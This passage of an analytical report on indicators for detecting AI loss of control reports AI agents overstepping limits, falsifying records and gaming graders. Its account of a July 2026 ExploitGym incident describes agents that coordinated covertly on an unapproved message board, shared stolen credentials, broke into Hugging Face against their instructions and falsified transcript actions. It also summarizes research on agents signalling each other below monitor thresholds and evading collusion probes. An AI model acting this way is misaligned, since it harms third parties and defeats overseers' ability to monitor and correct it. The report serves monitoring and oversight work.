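Suppose a model sabotages a safety test on 1 March. On 1 April the developer uses the test to approve a new model, and on 1 May that model begins to lead safety research. A warning on 15 March comes in time to stop the approval. A warning on 15 April is too late for that, but the developer can still withdraw the new model before others depend on its work. If the warning comes after 1 May, the developer also has to recheck everything the new model has produced, possibly including the checks on the original test. The lead time is therefore 31 days to prevent the approval and 61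 days to prevent the new model from leading safety research. If the pace of research doubles and each model still improves on the last by the same amount, both periods could halve.

A developer that finds one spoiled result may also not know when the sabotage began, so it can't be sure how far back to look. Recording which decisions depended on which results would help.

The lead times below are rough estimates of the time left before the developer acts on a spoiled result, assuming it does so about a month after the work is finished. The grades for Anthropic in autumn 2026 are judgements based on public statements, and on the assumption that the company doesn't make a measurement if it has published nothing about it.

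| Indicator and unit | What it can show | Lead time | Coverage grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that AI leads (% of all tasks) | Exposure | Months | Measured and examined now |
| Safety research tasks that AI leads (% of safety tasks) | Exposure where it matters most | Months | Measurable but not measured |
| Pace of model improvement (multiple of the earlier rate) | How quickly new work builds on old results | Months | Measured and examined now, with most of the key evidence redacted |
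| Staged tasks that a model spoils without a monitor noticing (%) | Ability to sabotage and weakness of review | Months | Measured and examined now |
| Claims in AI-written reports that the run records contradict (per 100 reports) | Cheating, error or sabotage | Days to weeks | Recorded but not examined |
| AI-led safety results that fail when somebody else repeats the work (%) | Spoiled results, whatever the cause | Days to weeks | Measurable but not measured |
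| Important errors that make a model look safer (% of all important errors) | Sabotage, if the usual share is known | None for the first errors, weeks for later ones | Measurable but not measured |
| Error rate on safety tasks minus error rate on matched tasks (percentage points) | Widespread sabotage of safety work | None for the first errors, weeks for later ones | Measurable but not measured |
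| Release decisions that depend on an AI-led result nobody has repeated (number per release) | How easily one spoiled result could cause harm | Up to a month | Measurable but not measured |
| How often a model would sabotage if it were sure that nobody would notice (%) | Reason to sabotage | Months | No known measure |

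## Third worked scenario: agents coordinate in secret

A developer can guard against sabotaged research by having a second agent repeat the work, but this fails if the two agents are cooperating. Covert coordination means that AI agents work together through channels, or for ends, that their operators have not approved. A testable version of the scenario might read:

> By 31 December 2027, several hundred agents that an AI developer is running in separate tests have broken into a company that stores hospital records. No person told them to do this or to contact one another. They planned it in messages left on a service that the developer had provided for another purpose. Some of the developer's staff saw messages but did not stop the tests. The hospitals can't open their records for thirty days.

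If no single agent could have carried out the break-in, the agents must have divided the work. Before that, they needed a common aim and a way to exchange messages, and earlier still they must have noticed one another. Throughout, anyone who could have stopped them either did not see the messages or did not understand them.

- T: agents cause serious harm together (A AND B AND C AND D AND E)
  - A: they notice one another
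  - B: they have a channel (B1 OR B2)
    - B1: they leave messages in a place that nobody meant for messages
    - B2: they hide a second meaning in messages on an approved channel
  - C: they share an aim (C1 OR C2)
    - C1: their tasks give them the same aim
    - C2: they adopt it from one another
  - D: they divide the work
  - E: no one sees or understands the exchange (E1 OR E2)
    - E1: nobody reads the record
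    - E2: somebody reads it but doesn't grasp what it means

The number of agents matters much more here than in the other two scenarios, because one agent can leave a message that the rest only have to find. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave such a message. A test of 100 agents has about a 1% chance of revealing this, but a batch of 20,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one agent that does it.

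The steps are also far from independent. A single shared service can let agents notice one another, exchange messages and assign work, so closing it may block steps A, B and D.

### An indicator for each step

For A, a developer can count the runs in which an agent refers to other agents that nobody told it about. The best place to look for these references is the chain of thought. A reference may have an innocent explanation, such as a file left over from an earlier run, but in a test meant to isolate agents, even one case is worth investigating.

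Staff can test B1 before any agent runs by putting a harmless marker in one test environment and trying to read it from another. If they can read it, a channel exists. Once agents are running, the developer can also count entries in shared services that don't fit the service's purpose. B2 is much harder to measure, because the messages are supposed to be there and look ordinary.

For C1, a monitor can track the share of tasks in a batch that no model has ever solved, because agents stuck on different impossible tasks share the problem of how to pass anyway. For C2, it can look for agents that drop their assigned goal after reading another agent's message.

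Division of labour should show up as separate runs using the same outside account, password or file. The developer would first have to exclude accounts it gave to all the runs.

E concerns people, so its main indicator is the time from the first alert about agents' communication to a decision by someone who understands the alert and has the authority to stop the run. A second indicator, for deliberate concealment, is the number of actions in a transcript that conflict with an independent log.

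### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents could install software from an internal package service, and they used that service as a message board.

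The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chain of thought, and 1.2 million message-board entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

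OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

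The first two visits covered only about 285 transcripts, which contained a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. To check it, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and probably the right agent for six more. Any developer could use this check to estimate how much its logs are missing.

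A more serious limit is that there was too much material for people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the investigation, wrote that they had "still only scratched the surface of what these agents did and why", according to Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*.

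#### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. An agent with an impossible task started the main board by asking for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and began to assign work. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing one another's actions. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

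The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave learning about the grader as a reason and 21 mentioned helping their peers. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents obtained the flags, so none of this effort could have raised their scores.

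The agents shared an aim because they faced impossible tasks (C1). OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents also took goals from one another (C2). One stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

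METR searched all the transcripts and found that no agent warned a person and at most six considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. But METR reports that the instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

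### From the first message to discovery

The first message boards appeared during training, two months before the attack. Willison dates the start of the training run to 7 May, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Most of the other dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the package service, asking for a missing file | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
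| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service, causing an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed the tests |
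| 8 July | Started new message boards | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 10 July | Found and shared Hugging Face users' passwords and access keys | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack the next day |

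OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet its responders had found a board on 27 June, and an internal team had seen the same kind of activity almost six weeks before the outage. This information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the board was erased, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents rebuilt the board by a different method within about two days.

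### Checking the tree against the records

The lead times below end at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. This is a cautious endpoint, since the agents first ran their own commands there about eleven hours later.

| Indicator | Where the trace was | Who examined it before the attack | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an agent refers to others it wasn't told about (A) | Transcripts | An internal team saw one agent on the board in late May | 59 days from the first message in May, 2.5 days from the first in July |
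| Markers that pass between test environments (B) | No trace, but a drill could have produced one | OpenAI had tested the sandbox but reports no test of this | At least 59 days |
| Entries that don't fit a shared service's purpose (B) | The package service's files | Responders, on 27 June | 59 days from the first message, about 14 from the alert |
| Tasks that no model has solved (C) | Results of earlier runs | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | More than 3 days, since the count was possible before the tests resumed |
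| Agents that drop their goal after reading a message (C) | Transcripts | Nobody in July | Up to 2.5 days |
| Separate runs that use the same outside password or key (D) | Message board and network records | Nobody in July | About 19 hours |
| Time from the first alert to a decision to stop (E) | Alerts and incident records | On-call staff, on 27 June | About 14 days |
| Recorded actions that an independent log contradicts (E) | Signs of falsification in the transcripts | Nobody until METR's investigation | About 1.5 days |

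The marker drill would have been especially valuable because the agents needed no security flaw to build the first board. OpenAI had given them all the same login for the package service. A test limited to sandbox escapes would have missed this.

The longest lead times assume that OpenAI would have fixed the cause. Deleting the first message in May would probably have gained very little, since the board came back so quickly in July. Acting early could also have changed the model. Training had rewarded severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, before anyone measured them. OpenAI later found that they had become more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

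The transcripts were the best source for several indicators, but OpenAI's automated monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since agents were openly discussing the board two and a half days before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitors during its review, when it already knew about the incident. If the estimate includes those improvements, it is biased in the monitors' favor.

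The alert of 27 June would earn the best coverage grade, "measured and examined now", but it didn't prevent the attack. A person looked at the right record two weeks before the attack and let the test continue (E2). The form should therefore also state who needs to hear about an indicator of communication between agents.

One incident can't show how often these indicators would raise false alarms. OpenAI found cases in training where agents left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test something, but it does not say how many of those notes led to nothing. Without that number, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for any row in the table.

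### Falsified records

Agents falsified actions or results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. METR found only small, obvious tests, and the agents that explained themselves wanted to fool the grader rather than people. The 7% is a minimum because the search missed falsification by the agent that had started the main board, and careful falsification would be hard to find.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but neither report establishes whether they did.

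A transcript is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent did than of what it was thinking. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, and their preparations for falsifying an action remained visible in the transcript. But a transcript without any suspicious action is less reassuring than it used to be. To establish what an agent did, investigators need a second record that the agent can't write to, such as a network log kept outside the test environment.

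A gap in a log may have an innocent cause, but a contradiction between two logs is much harder to explain. METR estimates that ordinary restarts of the test environments erased the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board.

### Would anyone have drawn this tree in April 2026?

Anyone who draws the tree now already knows about the message board, so a fairer test of backcasting is whether the research available before the incident would have led an analyst to the same branches.

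*Colosseum* (February 2026), a framework for auditing collusion, gives agents a secret channel and measures how their actions change. It uses the term "unprompted collusion" for cooperation that nobody asked for. An analyst who had read it would probably have included a shared aim. But the experimenters supplied the channel, so the study provides little evidence about how agents might find one.

In April, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposed detecting collusion from activity inside the models, partly because agents might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, even on channels the designer intended. This is B2 combined with a monitor that reads the messages without understanding them. In the study's main setting, two of four agents colluded, which does not show what 1,200 agents might do.

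Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Else Is In?* that research on collusion had largely assumed that the agents already knew their partners or had a channel. That research therefore mostly left out branches A and B1, where the July incident began. An analyst relying on it might have set the main alarm for coded language, whereas the agents in July mostly wrote abbreviated but readable English in a place that nobody was monitoring.

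Research outside the study of collusion came closer to what happened on other points. METR assessed internal agents in the spring and judged that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments. In June, Carlucci and colleagues listed delayed warnings, warnings buried in routine data and the lack of a named person to order a pause. Their study came out too late for an analyst working in April to use, but before the attack, and they anticipated the human failures of 27 June and 5 July better than the collusion researchers did.

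The impossible tasks were also foreseeable. ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. But it would have taken some imagination to see that impossible tasks could unite hundreds of agents with different assignments.

A tree from April would therefore probably have included the hidden exchange and the shared aim, but missed how the agents found one another and where they wrote. An alarm that worked even if the tree lacked the right branch, such as one for any unexpected internet connection, would have covered this gap. OpenAI's staff did see forbidden internet access in late May, and a better tree might have helped them understand why it mattered.

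### Finding a partner in public

Experiments published since July have tested some of the missing steps. Kaushik and colleagues studied A directly by putting three, five or seven agents in a simulated office chat about a software project and secretly giving two of them the aim of identifying each other. Neither knew who the other was, or whether there was another. A pair succeeded if each named the other within 15 rounds. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of model and group size.

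| Model | Advice on how to signal | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Without advice, Claude often held back to avoid detection, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself. Their scores of zero therefore don't mean they lacked the ability, as Claude's results with advice show. All the pairs had instructions to find each other, so the experiment measures what models can do, not whether they would try without being told to.

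The successful agents used vague remarks that fitted the work, such as returning to the same technical topic. Kaushik and colleagues explain this with two thresholds. If E is the strength of the evidence in a message, a partner responds when E reaches θ_C, and a monitor acts when E reaches θ_D. A message is safe for the pair if

θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

A monitor checks many innocent messages, so its threshold θ_D must be fairly high to avoid false alarms. But a higher θ_D lets agents hint more to each other without being flagged.

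No ordinary colleague reported a suspicious agent. At a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary agents, the monitors caught only 17–45% of the pairs that succeeded without advice. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 to 9, which would raise a starting probability of 1% to between 3% and 8%. Monitors that read the whole conversation afterwards also missed most of the pairs.

### Looking inside the models

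If the text doesn't reveal enough, a developer can examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in that activity. Earlier studies reported almost perfect results for probes that detect collusion, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that these probes mostly detected the instruction to collude.

They simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In each committee, three to eight agents discussed a choice for four rounds before voting. Some agents had secret instructions to push through the worse option. The new element was a group of agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

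The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random colluder above a random non-colluder. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The published probe scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers. Another method flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, a likelihood ratio of 1.04. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the model's input.

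Lead time was also a problem. A simple rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion was little better, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the option before voting.

Two further results are more encouraging. When the agents could choose freely whether to join, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 without seeing the instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of attempts. In another test, the researchers trained the secret goal into some agents' weights and gave no instructions, and the probes found those agents with a score of 0.995. The probes may have detected some other effect of the training, but this test is closer to the situation in July, when nobody had told the agents to collude.

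AI agents have also colluded without instructions in less dramatic settings. Mohsin and Rahman cite two studies that observed this, one among trading agents (Dou and colleagues, 2025) and one among agents reviewing each other's work (Shi and colleagues, 2026). They also cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues (2026) that split an attack among several copies of a model. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

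That is harder to know when the agents have different owners. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of suppliers' agents rigging an auction. The organiser sees only well-formed bids and can't inspect the suppliers' models, and no single transcript looks incriminating. In July, by contrast, a single company held nearly all the records.

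### Indicators and their coverage

The grades below are judgements about OpenAI in late 2026, based on its public statements, unless the table names another party. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and use models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each lead time is the time left before serious harm to an outside system. These estimates rely heavily on the July incident, so the lead times could be much shorter for faster agents.

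| Indicator and unit | Step | Lead time | Coverage grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an agent refers to others it wasn't told about (per 1,000 runs) | A | Days to weeks | Measured and examined now, since August 2026 |
| Markers that pass between supposedly isolated environments (number per drill) | B1 | Weeks to months | Measurable but not measured, though OpenAI is automating its tests of isolation |
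| Entries that don't fit a shared service's purpose (per day) | B1 | Days to weeks | Recorded but not examined |
| Severe unauthorised communication during training (per 1,000 runs) | A, B1 | Weeks | Measured and examined now, since August 2026 |
| Tasks that no model has ever solved (% of a batch) | C1 | Days, before the batch starts | Recorded but not examined, except for ExploitGym |
| Agents that drop their assigned goal after reading another agent's message (per 1,000 runs) | C2 | Hours to days | Recorded but not examined |
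| Separate runs that use the same outside account, password or file (largest number per hour) | D | Hours | Recorded but not examined |
| Time from the first alert to a decision by someone who can stop the run (minutes) | E2 | Months, if measured in drills | Measurable but not measured |
| Recorded actions that an independent log contradicts (per 1,000 actions) | E | Hours to days | Measurable but not measured |
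| Messages with a hidden meaning on approved channels, including between different owners' agents (per 1,000 messages) | B2 | Unknown | No known measure that works outside experiments |

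## What evaluations and logs already capture

The three worked tables list 30 indicators, ten for each scenario. Somebody measures and examines ten of them now.

| Coverage grade | Self-exfiltration | Sabotage of research | Covert coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured and examined now | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Recorded but not examined | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Measurable but not measured | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
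| No known measure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single organisation has this coverage, since the first two columns mostly describe Anthropic and the third describes OpenAI. Three of the ten examined indicators reached that grade only in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Five indicators of sabotage are graded as unmeasured on the assumption that a company that has published nothing isn't measuring anything, so actual coverage may be somewhat better. Some indicators are also far more informative than others, so a third of the indicators doesn't correspond to a third of the risk.

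### Where the gaps are

Both indicators of what a model can do get the top grade, while the eight indicators of its surroundings score much lower. Developers examine two of the eight. Another five, such as the time from an alert to a decision by someone who can stop the run, are not measured but could be without new science, using a drill or a regularly updated count.

The other 20 indicators concern conduct. This category covers both what a model tends to do and what it has done, because the same log entries are often evidence of both. Six of the 20 are examined now, and another six are recorded but unread. The group also includes all three indicators with no known measure.

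Coverage is best at the start of each scenario. If a model tried to copy itself, its developer would probably see it request and transfer the weights, but nobody examines any of the four indicators about computing power and surviving copies. For sabotage, the three examined indicators show how much research AI leads, how fast models improve and whether a model could spoil a task unnoticed, but none involves checking finished research. For coordination, OpenAI looks for agents that refer to one another, but apparently not for agents that adopt each other's goals or share a stolen password. This is unfortunate because later signs usually have fewer innocent explanations.

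The records are also concentrated among developers, who hold or could produce the data for 25 of the 30 indicators, three of them jointly with outside testers or hosting companies. AISI holds the data for one other indicator, and cloud providers hold the data for another.

### Monitoring inside the laboratories

Developers mostly monitor their own agents after the fact, using AI models to flag suspicious transcripts for people to judge, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes.

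OpenAI has published the highest coverage figure. Before the July attack, it said it used its most powerful models to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor had access to everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and the system sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. The system had found agents disguising commands, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and trying to manipulate users with planted instructions. It had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

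The 99.9% coverage figure depends on what counts as internal coding traffic. The cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face were outside that category at the time, so a company could report nearly complete coverage while tens of thousands of agents worked unmonitored. A coverage figure is useful only if the company also lists the places where its agents run and gives the share monitored in each.

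The 30 minutes is the time until a case goes to a person. OpenAI's description doesn't include the time until that person reaches a decision.

The monitor's miss rate is unknown. It flagged everything that employees had independently reported, and more, but one reader of OpenAI's announcement objected that employee reports are a low bar. A monitor can catch everything employees report and still miss behavior too subtle for either to notice. An OpenAI researcher replied that they thought today's models would reveal a plan to evade the monitor in their written reasoning, and that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

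According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitoring system has reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, and each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1% of traffic. That could still mean up to 100,000 cases of each kind for every ten million runs. The unmonitored 0.1%, mostly custom or local set-ups, could amount to another 10,000 runs.

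Anthropic relies on several layers of automated review, with very little human review at the end. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, Help Net Security's article on the study by Carlucci and colleagues, reports that people review roughly thirty summaries a week. The later figure of about 50 transcripts a week suggests some growth, though the two figures may not count the same thing. A risk score can also arrive when the agent's code is already in the shared codebase, and reviewers then have to find and undo the change.

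Companies publish only a small part of what they have found. Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). OpenAI still decides for itself which episodes to disclose as incidents.

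Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock agents down after the summer but that detection has not kept pace with capabilities. The tally is consistent with this. Of the seven indicators that somebody records but doesn't examine, six are in developers' own records, which developers could start reading without outside cooperation.

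### METR's catalogue

In METR's public catalogue, each of the 44 incidents has separate scores for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each score has four tiers based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent, from agents that stay within the task to agents that could resist an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 places each incident within its tier, based on how hard the overreach would have been for a person and how hard the deception would be to discover reliably.

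The incidents come from three places:

- 18 from METR's own capability tests
- 24 from public documents, of which 21 are in Anthropic's reports on its models and three in an OpenAI blog post
- two that companies shared anonymously

Nearly half of the catalogue therefore comes from publications by one developer, Anthropic. That probably reflects how much the company discloses more than how its models behave, so the catalogue can't be used to rank companies. It also leaves out some of METR's own findings, because METR's testers identified more than 100 solutions as cheating and kept only the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review.

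METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied". These measures weren't always applied, and some of the summer's incidents sat unread in transcripts for months. Somebody also had to notice an incident before it could enter the catalogue, so one that routine monitoring couldn't catch would probably be missing. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

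The conclusion is more certain for the known cases because the agents left the evidence in their logs, but the falsified records from July make it less reassuring.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The AISI-funded Observatory looks for incidents among ordinary users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The researchers searched X for posts that mention AI and either a word for deceptive behaviour or an expression of shock, and that include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed most of the irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and the researchers merged reports of the same event.

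| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that match the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that pass the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that score at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 means that scheming is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. About 74% of the incidents scored 5. None scored 9, and the only one that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

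Two people graded 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement), and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. But the researchers chose the 52 posts to include clear examples, so the check doesn't show how many of the 698 are false alarms.

The method is best at showing that a behavior occurs outside the laboratory. In one case, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, a coding agent that was only allowed to plan started a second agent with permission to make changes. Both resemble precursors in the worked scenarios. The researchers found no deliberate underperformance on tests, which users would rarely be able to see, so the Observatory is of little help with sabotaged research.

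The Observatory finds far more incidents than the older databases. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. The Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone.

#### What the rise shows

The counts below come from Shaffer Shane and colleagues for the first two periods and from Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) for the rest.

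| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

In late August, headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) compared July with June. But June's count was about half the previous peak of 10.5 cases a day in March, and the August record is only 8% above that peak. People presumably did not halve their use of AI agents between March and June, so the count must also depend on something other than use. Attention may be one factor, because the record period includes the days when Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July attack.

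The count can be written as a product:

incidents counted = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that reach the count

Only the second factor shows whether agents are behaving worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for the third. Between the first and last months of their study, incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that general interest in the subject doesn't explain. But if people ran 2.9 times as many agents in March as in October, the number of incidents per run would not have changed. The researchers accept that more use or better evidence in the posts could explain the rise. Evidence could improve, for example, because users who have read about scheming know what to screenshot.

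The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that a growing proportion of cases show more severe deception. This proportion is a better measure than the number of cases because it doesn't depend on the total number of runs. It still depends on which cases people post, and dramatic ones are more tempting to post.

Dividing incidents by the number of agent runs would show whether agents are misbehaving more often, provided the same monitor checks every run. Suppose a developer's monitor confirms 1,000 incidents in 10 million runs in June and 2,000 in 20 million runs in July. The count has doubled, but the rate is still one in 10,000. A monitor checks runs whether or not a user complains, so changes in reporting and attention wouldn't affect the rate either. Longer runs give an agent more chances to misbehave, so hours of agent work would be a better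 unit than runs. Whenever the developer improves the monitor, it should also run the new version over a stored sample of old transcripts. Otherwise, improved detection will look like an increase in misbehaviour.

Only developers and the companies that host agents have these figures. OpenAI's "less than 1% of traffic" is the nearest published equivalent, but it gives only an upper limit and covers the company's own coding agents, not the public's.

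### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice both cover loss of control, and Apollo Research notes that a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal does too. The Californian and European definitions of loss of control are incomplete, but the duties to assess and report are more definite.

| Duty | What it covers | Who receives the report | Deadline |
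|---|---|---|---|
| California: incidents | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California: internal use | Large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
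| EU code: incidents | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including self-exfiltration; deaths; other serious harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |
| EU code: risk assessment | Loss of control as one of four systemic risks | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market |

The two sets of rules differ most on the first scenario. If a model copied itself to outside servers and nobody was hurt, a company that follows the European code would have five days to report it. California would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. California's rule also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. The European duties apply to models on the EU market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a research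 model that never leaves its developer.

Both sets of rules are slow compared with the lead times in the worked tables. A large transfer of weights, for example, might leave two hours to act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes, whereas European deadlines run from 2 to 15 days. The reports are therefore mainly useful for helping people learn from one incident before the next.

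They also start late in the sequence, because most of the triggers are harms or completed breaches, which sit at or near the top event in a fault tree. In the July case, the alert that led staff to the agents' message board came two weeks before the attack, but it would probably not have been reportable in either jurisdiction.

On a generous reading, these duties could bring eight of the 30 indicators to a regulator. Risk assessments could include four: replication tests, staged sabotage tests, the share of research that AI leads, and the pace of model improvement. Neither set of rules requires those measurements. Incident reports could add transfers from the weight store, unexpected internet connections, attempts to get accounts or money, and falsified records, but only after one of them had contributed to a reportable incident. Another 18 would stay with the developer, including every drill,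 the failure rate when somebody repeats AI-led safety work, and the number of release decisions that rest on work nobody has repeated.

### Who can see what

Outsiders can find published figures for four indicators, the same four that a risk assessment might include. These figures measure what models could do and how much developers rely on them, but not how agents have behaved in real work. Outsiders can learn about that behavior from METR's 44 cases, the Observatory's counts and whatever companies choose to disclose. Investigators invited by a company, as METR has been, see much more, within limits that the company sets.

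A regulator can add confidential risk summaries and reports of serious incidents. It can also compare developers, which no developer can do alone. But it mostly learns what companies have already noticed, so the reports will leave out transcripts that nobody has read.

A developer could observe most of the remaining indicators. Of the 25 whose data developers hold or could produce, they examine nine, have data on six that they don't examine, and don't yet measure ten. A developer can't see beyond its own network, so it would need help from banks and cloud providers to trace a copy of its model running elsewhere.

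## Setting thresholds and deciding what follows an alarm

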